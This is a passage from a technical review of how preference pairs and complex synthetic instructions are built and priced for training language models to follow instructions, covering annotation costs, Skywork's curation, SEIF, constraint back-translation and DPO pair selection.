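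The next step is calibration, in which annotators practise on pairs with known labels. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports. Each had to label 20 practice pairs and match the researchers' labels on at least 80% of them, then pass a debriefing. A test this short screens out weak annotators only roughly, because someone who would agree with the researchers on 70% of pairs in the long run still has about a 24% chance of matching at least 16 of the 20 labels.

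Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The early batches are mainly for further calibration, and he expects the buyer to discard a larger share of them because of quality problems. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. If the six batches cost the same and the buyer discards the first two, each remaining pair effectively costs 50% more.

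The timetable is tight because the pairs should come from the model that the developer is training. The developer needs a working training pipeline and evaluations before the first batch arrives, or the data will become outdated while engineers build them. Postponing the order is difficult because vendors schedule their annotators weeks or months ahead. A first-time team may spend the last weeks collecting comparisons of answers from a model it has lost confidence in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never went into a final model.

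### Public human data

Outsiders can check little of this, because developers seldom publish human comparisons and explain how they collected them. In his book, Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In his lecture, he says there are "very few" such models. In both, he singles out NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best or largest recent releases.

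The newest of these, HelpSteer3-Preference, came out in 2025 and contains more than 40,000 comparisons labelled by people. It divides them into general chat, science and mathematics, programming, and languages other than English, so a developer interested in complex instructions would first have to pick out the prompts with several constraints.

HelpSteer3 is good general training data, but human labels alone do not make it the best dataset. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a report on a family of open reward models, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on each of the popular public preference datasets. The model trained on HelpSteer3 averaged 68.2 over seven benchmarks, compared with 63.6 for its predecessor, HelpSteer2. A mixture the research institute Ai2 prepared for one of its OLMo 2 models did slightly better, at 69.4. Combining all the datasets gave 68.9, so adding more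 public pairs did not help.

### How long a comparison takes

He, Qi and colleagues (2026) timed 32 professional annotators on ordinary chat in *PERSONAJUDGE*. The annotators read conversations of three to five turns and judged which of two replies was more helpful, or which was more harmless, with ties allowed. Helpfulness judgments took 57.4 seconds on average (median 47), and harmlessness judgments took about the same. These times exclude pauses longer than 30 seconds, so an employer who pays by the hour would pay for more time.

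Annotators declared a tie, which yields no usable pair, in 31% of these judgements on helpfulness and 44% of those on harmlessness. Dividing the average time per judgement by the share with a winner gives about 83 seconds per usable label for helpfulness and 100 for harmlessness. Forcing annotators to choose would remove the ties, but the labels that replaced them would be close to guesses.

Harder material takes much longer to compare. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 wrote deliberately demanding questions about reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. A small Llama model wrote two long answers to each question, and annotators compared them. A plain comparison took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, with outliers excluded.

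Those questions called for reasoning and synthesis, but they did not come with long lists of constraints. The time annotators would need for complex instructions depends on the number and type of constraints. At ten seconds per constraint per answer, checking two answers takes two minutes for the six constraints in the delivery notice and nearly seven minutes for an instruction with twenty. Checking a word limit takes less than ten seconds with a counting tool, while checking a factual claim that requires a web search takes much longer.

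Comparisons of research reports are probably slower still. Lv and colleagues collected preferences for more than 5,000 queries and required at least three experts to read both reports in full for each query. If the work was spread evenly, each expert made at least 940 comparisons, which would have taken about 109 hours even at the 419 seconds per comparison that CH-Wang and colleagues measured. The reports were also hard to tell apart, because the researchers had kept only the two best candidates for each query. Including an obviously weak report would have made the choice faster but less useful for training their model.

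### Why one label may not be enough

Annotators who read carefully can still disagree. CH-Wang and colleagues found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 on the 100 items that all four of their annotators labelled. This statistic measures agreement among several people, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each answer wins half of the time, a kappa of 0.47 means that two annotators agree on about 74% of pairs.

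In a simple model where every pair has a correct label and annotators make mistakes independently, agreement on 74% of pairs implies that each annotator is right about 84% of the time, since two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. A majority of three is right about 93% of the time. Paying for three labels per pair instead of one reduces the share of wrong labels from about 16% to 7%.

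This assumes that a correct label exists. A vote on Answers A and B only shows which priority is more common among the annotators. More votes will not make A and B a dominance pair, although a close result can be a sign to the developer that the pair is mixed.

Asking for reasons can be a better use of an annotator's time. In the same study, annotators also marked passages they liked or disliked and ticked boxes to explain why. This raised the time per comparison by 9%, from 419 to 455 seconds. It added little work because they had already read both answers closely. Spoken explanations take far longer. He et al. had annotators replay their own sessions and talk through their decisions, which added about 275 seconds to each helpfulness item.

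The marks can produce more training pairs. CH-Wang and colleagues had the original model revise one disliked passage at a time, and paired the text before each revision with the text after it. Annotators marked 4.7 disliked passages per answer, so a session could yield 10.4 pairs, including the original comparison, at roughly 44 seconds of human time per pair. Nobody checks each revision, though, so the pairs include the model's attempts to fix a fault whether or not they succeeded.

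CH-Wang and colleagues warn against simply counting pairs, and their training results support this. People compared the trained models on 40 test prompts, and the wins and losses were summarised as Elo scores. The model trained on 277 ordinary comparisons scored 1465. A model trained on 277 revision pairs scored 1620, and using all 1,303 revision pairs raised this only to 1634, so most of the benefit came from the kind of pair rather than the number. The test was small, and the 95% interval for the gap between the best model and the one trained on ordinary comparisons ran from 4 to 247 points.

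### A budget for 10,000 pairs

At 419 seconds each, 10,000 comparisons take 1,164 hours, or 3,492 hours with three annotators per pair. To estimate the labour budget, the table assumes hourly rates of $20 for general annotators and $100 to $150 for specialists such as lawyers or engineers.

| Material | Time per label | Hours, one label per pair | Hours, three labels per pair | Three labels at $20 an hour | Three labels at $100–150 an hour |
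|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat replies | 57 s | 159 | 478 | $10,000 | $48,000–72,000 |
| Long answers to hard questions | 419 s | 1,164 | 3,492 | $70,000 | $349,000–524,000 |
| The same, with marked passages | 455 s | 1,264 | 3,792 | $76,000 | $379,000–569,000 |

No developer has reported paying these amounts. The estimate combines timings from different studies with assumed wages, and the specialist figures also assume that specialists read as fast as the annotators in the timing studies. The estimate leaves out the vendor's margin, the work of writing instructions, calibration, ties and discarded batches. Lambert's $500,000 falls within the specialist range for long answers, but he does not say how many pairs such a contract covers.

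A larger omission is that the budget treats every pair annotators read as usable, even when neither answer dominates. With ten constraints, each of which an answer meets 75% of the time, only about 23% of random pairs are dominance pairs. To find 10,000 of them, annotators would have to read about 43,000 pairs. At 419 seconds each, this takes 5,000 hours for one label per pair and 15,000 for three. At $20 an hour, three labels per pair would cost about $300,000 instead of $70,000. A developer can lower this cost by using programs to check the hard constraints first and discarding pairs in which each answer meets a constraint that the other fails.

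These costs explain the early interest in replacing human annotators with models. In 2024, Qin, Song and colleagues compared experts, crowd workers and GPT-4 as annotators for *InFoBench*, a benchmark that splits instructions into separate yes-or-no requirements. They concluded that GPT-4, a 2023 model, was effective at checking these requirements and cheaper than human annotators.

### Why Skywork paid so much less

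Liu and colleagues estimate that each pair their team labelled cost between $0.10 and $0.70. In the budget above, a single label for a pair of long answers costs about $2.33 at $20 an hour, and three cost about $7. At specialist rates, three labels cost between $35 and $52.

The difference comes mainly from the task. Skywork's annotators worked on already published pairs, so the team did not have to generate answers or keep up with a changing model. Each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. A 57-second chat comparison at $20 an hour would cost $0.32, well inside Skywork's range, so the price is normal for easy material.

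The team also did much to make the pairs easier to judge. Before a person saw a pair, language models had described the task, listed the qualities a user would want and written a guideline for judging that pair. Models had also checked many of the factual, mathematical and programming answers. Annotators gave priority to pairs with an objective answer and little room for controversy, and they discarded a pair if they could not tell which answer was better.

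The price was also lower because some of the researchers labelled pairs without pay in the later stages. The whole group of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels in total. At the estimated price per pair, the total cost would be between $8,000 and $82,000.

A developer collecting preferences on complex instructions could not count on the same price. Discarding unclear pairs would sensibly remove comparisons like A against B, but annotators would have to read many of them to find enough clear ones. The Skywork pool also consisted mostly of other kinds of task. In the sample that models classified, information requests and programming made up 73% of the prompts, while planning and editing together made up about 1%.

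### Whether a few well-placed labels are enough

Liu and colleagues address the cost of human labels by using them to guide a much larger amount of automatic labelling. Their final training set has 26 million pairs, of which people verified fewer than 500,000. They call the human-verified pairs "gold" and the pairs labelled by language models "silver".

The procedure starts by training a reward model on silver pairs and testing it on gold ones. Wherever it does badly, the system searches the unlabelled pool for similar pairs. The number it retrieves for each gold pair depends on $p$, the probability that the reward model assigns to the human choice:

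$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5,\\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

If the reward model prefers the wrong answer, the system fetches eight similar pairs. If the reward model is right but unsure ($p = 0.6$), the system fetches four, and if it is right and confident ($p = 0.95$), only one. Several language models then label the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. A human label therefore both exposes a weakness in the reward model and shows the language models how to judge similar cases.

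After eight rounds, the team stopped collecting new human labels and turned to the remaining tens of millions of public pairs. It kept using the existing gold pairs as examples for the language models and as the only training data for another reward model. The system kept a public pair if this last model agreed with the published label and either the best earlier reward model or the language models agreed too. In a sample check, people agreed with 86% of the labels that this filter kept and with 92% of the system's reversals of published labels that seemed wrong.

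To measure what people contributed, Liu and colleagues repeated the eight rounds with models alone. The table shows the average benchmark scores of reward models trained on an early version of the data.

| Curation after eight rounds | Selected pairs | Selected pairs plus reversed ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | – |
| Models only | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Models and people | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Human involvement added about five points on the selected pairs and more than eight when the reversed pairs were included. In a separate test of one round, filtering by language models alone improved the starting reward model by only 0.1 points, while human filtering improved it by 2.3.

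The value of human labels depended heavily on what the annotators were given. In another experiment, the starting reward model scored 71.0. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the score to 71.4. Labels made with model-written criteria for each pair raised it to 72.1, and labels made under the full protocol, which included search engines and language models for checking facts and code, raised it to 74.2. A developer who pays for plain comparisons may therefore get little for the money. A complex instruction already contains a partial list of criteria, so giving annotators criteria for each pair should be cheap.

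The comparison between people and models is weakened by its reliance on language models from 2024 and 2025, and because Liu and colleagues could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models on the whole pool. When all their language models voted as a panel, they averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, level with the main 8-billion-parameter reward model. Better judges may therefore need less human guidance today, but testing this would require repeating the eight rounds with current models.

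The other weakness is that people produced the gold labels with the help of language models and the same protocol, so measuring agreement with those labels favours the full combination. On objective questions, the combination matched 93% of the gold labels, compared with 81% for people without model assistance and 75% for language models alone, but this does not show that 93% of the combination's labels were correct.

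Liu and colleagues also draw a hopeful lesson for smaller budgets. Early in a training run, after 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of a 16-million-pair version, their reward model had already passed the best earlier open one, which was almost nine times its size. But the process that produced those pairs had used the human labels from every round. The cost of the human work is largely fixed, so training on fewer of the resulting pairs does not reduce it proportionally.

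Their sample budget has a similar problem. A team with $50,000 would spend $25,000 on 50,000 gold labels at $0.50 each, and the rest on 500,000 silver labels at $0.05 each and several million automatically filtered pairs at $0.01 each. The silver labels alone would use up the second $25,000, and each million filtered pairs would cost another $10,000, so the plan exceeds the budget.

The results for complex instructions are encouraging but incomplete. RewardBench 2, one of the seven benchmarks, has a category for following precise instructions, in which no earlier conventional reward model in the comparison reached 50%. Skywork's main 8-billion-parameter model reached 66.2%, though this was still its weakest category. The six other models in the series, trained on the same pairs, scored between 40% and 49%. Good general curation evidently helps with explicit constraints, but the gain depends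 on the model trained on the data.

Another way to save money is to decide separately for each item whether it needs a person. Miranda, Wang and colleagues at Ai2 did this in *Hybrid Preferences* (2024). Using about 10,000 comparisons with both human and model labels, they trained a predictor of how well a reward model would perform when trained on different mixtures of the two. They then used its predictions to choose which items to send to people. The resulting mixtures produced better reward models than either human or model labels alone, and prompts of moderate complexity were among those that benefited most from human labels.

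Routing can also work within a single instruction. In the delivery notice, programs and a language model can settle four of the six constraints, leaving the annotator to judge the tone and any doubtful apology. The annotator would still have to read both notices, but would make four judgements instead of twelve and would see only the pairs that earlier checks had not shown to be mixed.

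## Writing the complex instructions

Before anyone can label preference pairs, the developer needs instructions with several constraints. Only a minority of ordinary chat messages contain such instructions, so developers synthesise most of their training instructions from simpler requests or existing answers.

### What people ask for

In *WildIFEval*, Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) counted the constraints in real requests to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people try out language models. They took the first message of each conversation and removed code, toxic language and non-English text. They used a Llama model to estimate how likely each message was to be a writing task with constraints, and kept the top 10%. GPT-4o then split these messages into separate constraints.

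The resulting 7,523 tasks have 3.25 constraints on average. The average for all chat messages must be lower, because the selection favoured messages with obvious constraints. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024) gives a similar average, 3.5, for a test set of 302 real instructions. The delivery notice has six constraints, which makes it more demanding than most requests of this kind.

The users in *WildIFEval* most often specified what the answer should include, avoid or emphasise. They rarely wrote their constraints as a list. Lior and colleagues also noticed that some of the requests with the most constraints were attempts to trick the model into making toxic or controversial statements, so a developer who picks the longest real messages will collect those too.

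When Lior and colleagues gave 14 models more constraints, the models were less likely to meet all of them, but the share of individual constraints they met stayed about the same. Harada and colleagues tested constraints that a program can check and found that each one became harder to meet as others were added. Content constraints may interfere with each other less than rules about length and layout. The two studies also differ in how they checked the constraints, since Lior and colleagues used a judge model.

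Instructions for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, are much longer. For *AGENTIF*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected the system prompts (standing instructions from the developer) of 50 agents, 40 from public code and 10 from industry. GPT-4o drafted user requests for these prompts, and people rewrote the requests. The 707 instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, and the longest has 15,630 words. Qi and colleagues report that about 43% of constraints in real applications are conditional. About a quarter of the instructions also contain a constraint that governs other constraints, for example by setting which takes priority.

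The best model in their test met every constraint in only 27.2% of the instructions, and no model met more than 59.8% of the individual constraints. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but Claude Opus 4.7, from 2026, met not much more in a later test, 66.1% of the individual constraints (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026, *SEIF*).

### Whether one constraint at a time is enough

If a model could learn each constraint separately and then combine them, developers would not need complex instructions for training. *From Complex to Simple* (He, Zeng and colleagues, Fudan University, 2024) tested this by training two chat models from 2023 on instructions from IFEval and FollowBench. The training instructions had either mostly one constraint or mostly more than three.

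Training on combinations of constraints slightly improved both models' results on held-out FollowBench instructions, while training on single constraints slightly lowered them. Vicuna-7B met every constraint 34.2% of the time before training, 33.6% after training on single constraints and 36.4% after training on combinations. For LLaMA2-13B, the figures were 32.6%, 30.2% and 33.6%.

The results behind this average are uneven. Vicuna gained 11 points on instructions with two constraints and 10 on those with three, but lost 9 on those with four and 2 on those with five. On IFEval, LLaMA2 even did marginally better after training on single constraints. This is weak evidence for a claim that many later papers start from, and it comes from models that are now very old. Later work still combines constraints but often introduces the combinations gradually, as *Instructions are all you need* does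 with its curriculum.

### Attaching constraints from templates

The oldest way to produce such combinations requires little use of a language model. The developer starts from a simple request, such as "Write a notice to a customer whose delivery will be late." A program picks a few templates from a list, such as "Use at most [N] words", "Use exactly [N] bullet points" and "Do not use the word [W]". It fills the gaps with 80, three and "sorry", and adds the resulting sentences to the end of the request.

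He and colleagues did this with 1,467 simple requests from three public datasets, usually adding three to five constraints to each. They prepared eight wordings for every type of constraint, because models can react differently to sentences with the same meaning. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues built their training prompts in the same way, from 26 types of template.

To avoid contradictions, the developer lists the pairs of constraint types that cannot go together, such as "all lowercase" and "all capitals", and the program rejects any draw that contains both. With 26 types there are only 325 pairs, so one person can check them all. But a list of pairs misses conflicts that only arise among three constraints. For example, an answer cannot have three bullet points, at least 30 words per bullet point and at most 80 words in total, although any two of these constraints are compatible. Catching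 such a conflict requires doing arithmetic on the numbers in the templates or trying to write the answer.

This method is almost free, and every constraint comes with a program that checks it. However, the constraints have nothing to do with the task. A template can ban the word "sorry" from the delivery notice, but no general list of templates would contain the rule about refunds for prepaid orders.

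### Having a model expand the request

A language model can supply constraints that fit the task. The developer gives it the simple request and a list of constraint types with examples, and asks it to add constraints. For the delivery notice, it might propose a formal tone, the new date and a sentence on refunds if the customer has already paid. It might also propose requiring the courier's name, which the order record does not contain.

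Developers try to write prompts that prevent such faults. In *MulDimIF* (2025), the prompt requires that a new constraint not conflict with earlier ones and that the rewritten question state every constraint explicitly. The prompt in *EIFBENCH* (2025) requires six to ten constraints for each part of a task and excludes any that nobody could assess, such as responding within five seconds. *CIFE* (2025), which covers programming, adds a second pass in which a model explains whether each constraint is relevant to the task and drops those that are not.

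A prompt cannot guarantee any of this, so the developer also needs a filter. One option is to ask a model whether a single answer could meet all the constraints. The filter prompt in *SEIF* treats two constraints as conflicting only if they are provably incompatible, for example if the text must be all lowercase and the second paragraph must begin with "Agreement". An instruction that combines a tight word limit with a long list of required content is merely difficult, so it passes the filter. Without this distinction, a cautious model would throw out the hardest instructions, which are often the most useful.

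The other option is to try the instruction out on a model. Amazon researchers did this for Rufus-Air, which they trained from the open 106-billion-parameter base model GLM-4.5-Air (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Rufus-Air*). They began with human-written instructions that each had a single constraint. A larger teacher model, Qwen3-235B, expanded these to between two and six constraints and wrote a short Python program to check each constraint. The researchers combined the results with existing user queries. They then dropped any prompt that the teacher could not satisfy in four attempts or on which the model in training succeeded more than 80% of the time, which left about 14,000 prompts.

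Discarding instructions that the teacher fails four times removes almost every real contradiction, as well as checking programs so faulty that they reject correct answers. It also removes some sound instructions, because a teacher that succeeds a quarter of the time still has a 32% chance of failing four times in a row. Programs that accept bad answers can pass both filters.

Chang and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO, rewarding an answer only if it met every constraint. The table shows the effect of this stage.

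| Benchmark | Main content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Constraints that a program can check | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| IFBench | Constraints that a program can check | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| Multi-challenge | Instructions spread over a conversation | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| AdvancedIF | Complex instructions, conversations and system prompts | 45.5 | 62.9 |

These are large gains for a model that was already good, and its scores on science and mathematics questions barely fell. The gains cannot all be attributed to the synthetic prompts, because the same stage included 13,000 synthetic conversations in which one model, playing the user, tried to make another fail by revising its requests or adding distractions. Chang and colleagues did not train on either dataset alone, but the conversations probably account for much of the gain on Multi-challenge, while the gain on IFBench seems more likely to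 come from the 14,000 prompts.

The same training gave smaller gains when the team applied it to an earlier version of the model that had not gone through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

### Deriving constraints from a good answer

In constraint back-translation, the developer works backwards from a request and a good answer, identifying the constraints the answer already meets and adding them to the request. *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper by most of the researchers behind *AGENTIF*, gave the method its name and presents it as a way to reduce both cost and noise.

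Suppose the shop has Answer C, the notice that mentions the refund and does not apologise. A program counts its words and bullet points, and a language model identifies the formal tone, the date and the refund. The developer adds these details to the original one-line request.

The constraints cannot contradict each other, because one text meets them all. The only check needed is whether the answer has each property that the model attributed to it. The method also supplies a fully compliant answer, which was the hardest thing to find by sampling. However, this answer may come from a person or another model, so the pair may not be on-policy.

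*RECAST* (2025) combines this idea with templates. The pipeline starts from a public set of instructions and answers that Ai2 prepared for its Tülu 3 models. Programs test each answer for countable properties and, when they find one, fill in a matching template. A language model looks for properties that can't be counted, such as style. The properties found this way form a pool of constraints for the answer. A model compares the pool with the original instruction, finds the constraints that the instruction lacks and adds them. The resulting dataset, RECAST-30K, pairs the enhanced instructions with enhanced answers. If a pipeline revises an answer after drawing constraints from it, someone has to check the new version against those constraints.

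The guarantee of consistency is also useful for testing. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) derives constraints on length, keywords, method, style and structure only from model answers that solved the task. The constraints it adds are therefore known to be compatible with a correct solution.

Back-translation recovers conditions and prohibitions poorly. Answer C contains a sentence about refunds, but nothing in it shows that the sentence depends on prepayment. The notice contains no apology, but it also leaves out many other things, and the text doesn't show which omissions were intended. A careless pipeline will also turn accidental features into requirements, such as demanding exactly 36 words because Answer C happens to have 36.

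### Instructions that follow the model's weaknesses

All three methods produce a fixed set of instructions, which becomes too easy as the model improves. Ren and colleagues tried to solve this with SEIF, a training loop in which the model learns to write instructions for itself. They start with two copies of the same model. The instructor adds constraints to a simple request, and the follower answers the new request. Two more copies of the latest follower serve as filter and judge, so the method needs no stronger teacher.

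The judge works out $A$, the share of constraints that the answer meets. The follower's reward is $A$. The instructor's reward for an instruction $x$ is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - A & \text{if } x \text{ passes the filter},\\ 0 & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

If the instructor adds five constraints to the delivery notice and the follower meets three, the follower gets a reward of 0.6 and the instructor gets 0.4. Training alternates between the two with GRPO for three rounds, so the instructor learns to write constraints that the follower can't yet meet, and the follower learns to meet them.

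The filter is essential because the instructor would otherwise be rewarded for contradictions. No response can satisfy both "do not apologise" and "begin with 'We are sorry'", so an instruction that demands both guarantees a failure. Ren and colleagues tested the filter's effect with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 47.0 before training on CFBench, a benchmark of realistic requests with many constraints. Training raised the score to 51.0 with the filter but lowered it to 45.0 without it.

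The table gives results before and after three rounds. The IFEval and CFBench figures are the percentage of instructions followed in full, and the AgentIF figures are the percentage of individual constraints met.

| Model | IFEval | CFBench | AgentIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.6 → 47.5 | 22 → 24 | 42.8 → 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.9 → 78.6 | 47 → 51 | 54.2 → 60.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 → 78.4 | 34 → 36 | 53.4 → 57.4 |
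| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.7 → 81.9 | 66 → 69 | 57.4 → 62.6 |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | 74.9 → 80.0 | 55 → 60 | 54.5 → 58.2 |

The gains are modest but consistent, and more than half of them depend on the changing instructions. With a fixed instructor, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached only 75.9 on IFEval and 48 on CFBench. In a blind comparison, people preferred the trained model's answers in 62.8% of cases and the original model's in 19.7%.

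The loop adds little after the third round, as the fourth and fifth rounds each changed IFEval scores by at most 0.3 points. Three passes over the data in the first round and one in each later round gave the best results. Using three passes in every round lowered the Qwen model's IFEval score from 78.6 to 75.8, which Ren and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the most recent instructions.

The two supervising copies are not very accurate either. The judge agreed with people on 73% to 74% of its decisions. The filter correctly classified about 80% of 400 test instructions, half of which people had altered to contain a conflict. If its errors are equally common in both directions, fewer than 3% of the instructions that pass are contradictory when a tenth of the instructor's output is, and about 10% are when 30% of the output is. In both cases the filter also discards a fifth of the sound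 instructions. Its accuracy may be lower in actual use, because people wrote the conflicts in the test, whereas training rewards the instructor for any instruction that passes the filter.

### How synthetic instructions go wrong

A contradictory instruction spoils a preference pair because every answer must break at least one constraint. If one notice obeys the ban on apologies and the other begins with the required apology, neither is clearly better, and the label records an arbitrary choice. A developer can use the results of the checks to find such conflicts. If many answers meet one constraint and many meet another, but none meets both, the two probably conflict. Sometimes the recipe itself allows contradictions. The SEIF instructor could choose from 25 constraint types, including "contradictory constraints", with the example of a five-character quotation of 1,000 words.

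Pointless constraints are harder to detect, because a model can obey them. One example from Ren and colleagues starts with a request to turn four facts about a restaurant (its name, Indian food, a low customer rating and a café nearby) into a sentence. By the third round, the response must include specific adjectives about the ambience and service quality. None of the four facts describes the ambience, so a model has to make something up to earn the full reward. In another example, the task is to write a conversation between two people, and from the second round the response must have exactly three bullet points in lowercase.

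When Chang and colleagues added desirable but optional criteria to their training, bringing the total to about ten per instruction, the model began to write long, repetitive answers aimed at covering as many criteria as possible. Its answers became shorter when the training used only required criteria.

Synthetic sets also tend to contain too many countable constraints, because these are the easiest to write and check. The SEIF list of hard constraints includes the number of times a letter appears and the number of words in capitals, which few customers care about. Surge AI, a data vendor with a commercial interest in expert-written prompts, makes the same complaint about IFEval. Countable constraints are still worth including, because length was the type that models in *WildIFEval* most consistently got wrong. One warning sign is a large share of constraints that would fit any request equally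 well, such as "Use no commas", unlike the refund rule, which is specific to the delivery notice.

A model trained on such data may improve on the test without getting better at following instructions in general. He and colleagues took their constraint types from IFEval and based their wordings on phrases from its test set, so a higher IFEval score is weak evidence that a model follows other instructions better. In the comparison by Ren and colleagues, the specialised model VERIF-8B beat GPT-4o on IFEval, with 87.1 against 84.8, but scored only 41 on CFBench, where GPT-4o scored 65. Part of this gap may be because VERIF-8B is a small model and much of CFBench is in Chinese.

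Early synthetic data had similar results on instructions from real agents. Qi and colleagues tested Crab-DPO-7B, which their group had trained with constraint back-translation. It met 47.2% of the individual constraints, compared with 46.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general model of the same size, but Crab-DPO-7B followed slightly fewer instructions in full.

More recent methods generalise better. All five SEIF models improved on AgentIF, by 3.7 to 6.3 points, although they were trained only on synthetic constraints added to simple requests. Rufus-Air gained 17.4 points on AdvancedIF, whose prompts were written by people, but only 4 points on IFEval in the same training stage. Both projects used reinforcement learning and mixed constraints that can be checked by counting with ones that need judgement, so it is unclear which choice led to the gains. A developer who relies on IFEval alone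 may overestimate a model's improvement or, as with Rufus-Air, underestimate it.

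## Making pairs by varying the answer

A developer with a set of complex instructions still needs two answers to each, one better than the other. The developer can have the model write several answers and rank them by how many constraints they meet. The developer can also make the two answers differ on purpose, for example by hiding a constraint from the model when it writes the answer to be rejected.

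### Sampling answers and ranking them

A model might write eight delivery notices, including Answers A to D. C meets all six constraints, A and B meet five, and D meets four. The developer can pair C with D, for a gap of two constraints, or with A, for a gap of one. Developers call this way of making pairs rejection sampling.

In *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2024) studied which of these pairs teach a model the most. They had a large Llama model write about 48,000 prompts with four, five or six constraints each. The constraints came from a list of 23 that a program can check, such as a maximum word length or a one-sentence summary at the end. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then wrote 64 answers to each prompt. Kim and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on pairs in which the chosen and rejected answers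 each had a fixed score, for example five constraints met by the chosen answer and two by the rejected one.

The table gives results for prompts with five constraints, and all the sets of pairs are the same size. The third column is an estimate of how often the chosen answer dominates, assuming that each answer's failures fall on random constraints. The last two columns show the percentage of instructions the model followed in full after training, on IFEval and on the researchers' own test prompts with five constraints. Before training, the figures were 71.7% and 14.2%.

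| Chosen answer meets | Rejected answer meets | Chosen answer dominates (estimate) | IFEval | Own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 100% | 76.3% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 3 | 100% | 74.1% | 17.3% |
| 5 | 4 | 100% | 72.4% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 76.6% | 19.4% |
| 4 | 2 | 60% | 74.6% | 18.0% |
| 4 | 3 | 40% | 72.8% | 16.7% |

What matters most is how many more constraints the chosen answer meets than the rejected one. A gap of three constraints raised the IFEval score by almost five points, while a gap of one raised it by about one point. At the same gap, it made hardly any difference whether the chosen answer met all five constraints or only four. A developer who cannot find a perfect answer can therefore use a nearly perfect one, provided that the rejected answer is much worse.

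Mixed pairs also did less harm here than one might expect. If failures are random, a fifth of the pairs in the fourth row are mixed, yet the model did as well with that row as with the first. In the fourth row, the preferred answer is better on 3.2 constraints on average and worse on only 0.2. The real share of mixed pairs was probably lower than a fifth, because some constraints are so hard that both answers fail them.

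In the experiment on reverse preference optimisation, pairs that differed on one constraint gave weaker results, which Huang, Lin and colleagues blamed on judge errors. Kim and colleagues checked answers with programs, so judge errors cannot be the whole explanation. When two answers differ on only one constraint, most of the differences between them are unrelated to the constraints, and DPO trains the model on all of these differences.

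In their abstract, Kim and colleagues recommend mixing large and small gaps, but the evidence for this is weak. Adding pairs with smaller gaps raised the IFEval score from 78.5% to 80.0% with four-constraint prompts, but lowered it from 78.9% to 78.5% with five-constraint prompts. They say these results are too mixed for a definite conclusion.

They also compared prompts of different lengths while keeping the gap at three constraints. Training on prompts with four, five and six constraints gave IFEval scores of 79.7%, 79.5% and 77.8%. On the longest test prompts, which had six constraints, the scores were 14.3%, 14.7% and 12.3%, so training on the longest prompts gave the lowest score even there. But when the pairs came from tree search, a more elaborate sampling method, the three scores on the six-constraint test were almost equal.

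The rejected answers clearly help. On a test with four constraints, the model followed 27.8% of the instructions before training and 28.2% after learning to imitate the chosen answers alone. After DPO on the same chosen answers together with the rejected ones, it followed 36.7%. The training constraints also differed from the IFEval constraints in the tests, so the model had learned more than how to follow the particular constraints it was trained on.

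### Giving both answers the same opening

If a model writes two notices separately, their wording will differ from the first line onward. One may begin "Your order will arrive later than planned" and the other "We are writing about your delivery". Tree search removes part of this difference by building both notices from the same opening.

The model writes a stretch of text, then several alternative continuations, then continuations of those. To value an unfinished notice, the program has the model complete it several times and averages the share of constraints that the completed notices meet. It adds the model's own assessment with a small weight. The search then follows the continuation $a$ of the text $s$ with the highest value of

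$$Q(s,a) + c\,\Pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average value found so far, $\Pi$ is a score that the model gives the continuation, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for rarely tried continuations, which keeps the search from settling too early on the first good one. When the search ends, the developer pairs two branches that split at the same point. In the delivery notice, both might contain the same greeting and the same bullet with the new date, but then one continues with the refund and the other with the service team.

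A shared opening has an exact effect in DPO. Suppose that the chosen answer consists of an opening $s$ followed by $u$, and the rejected answer of the same $s$ followed by $v$. The model writes from left to right, so the probability of the opening is the same in both answers and cancels from the loss:

$$\log\frac{\pi(su \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(su \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(sv \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(sv \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi(u \mid x,s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(u \mid x,s)} - \log\frac{\pi(v \mid x,s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid x,s)}.$$

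Training therefore acts only on the text after the branch.

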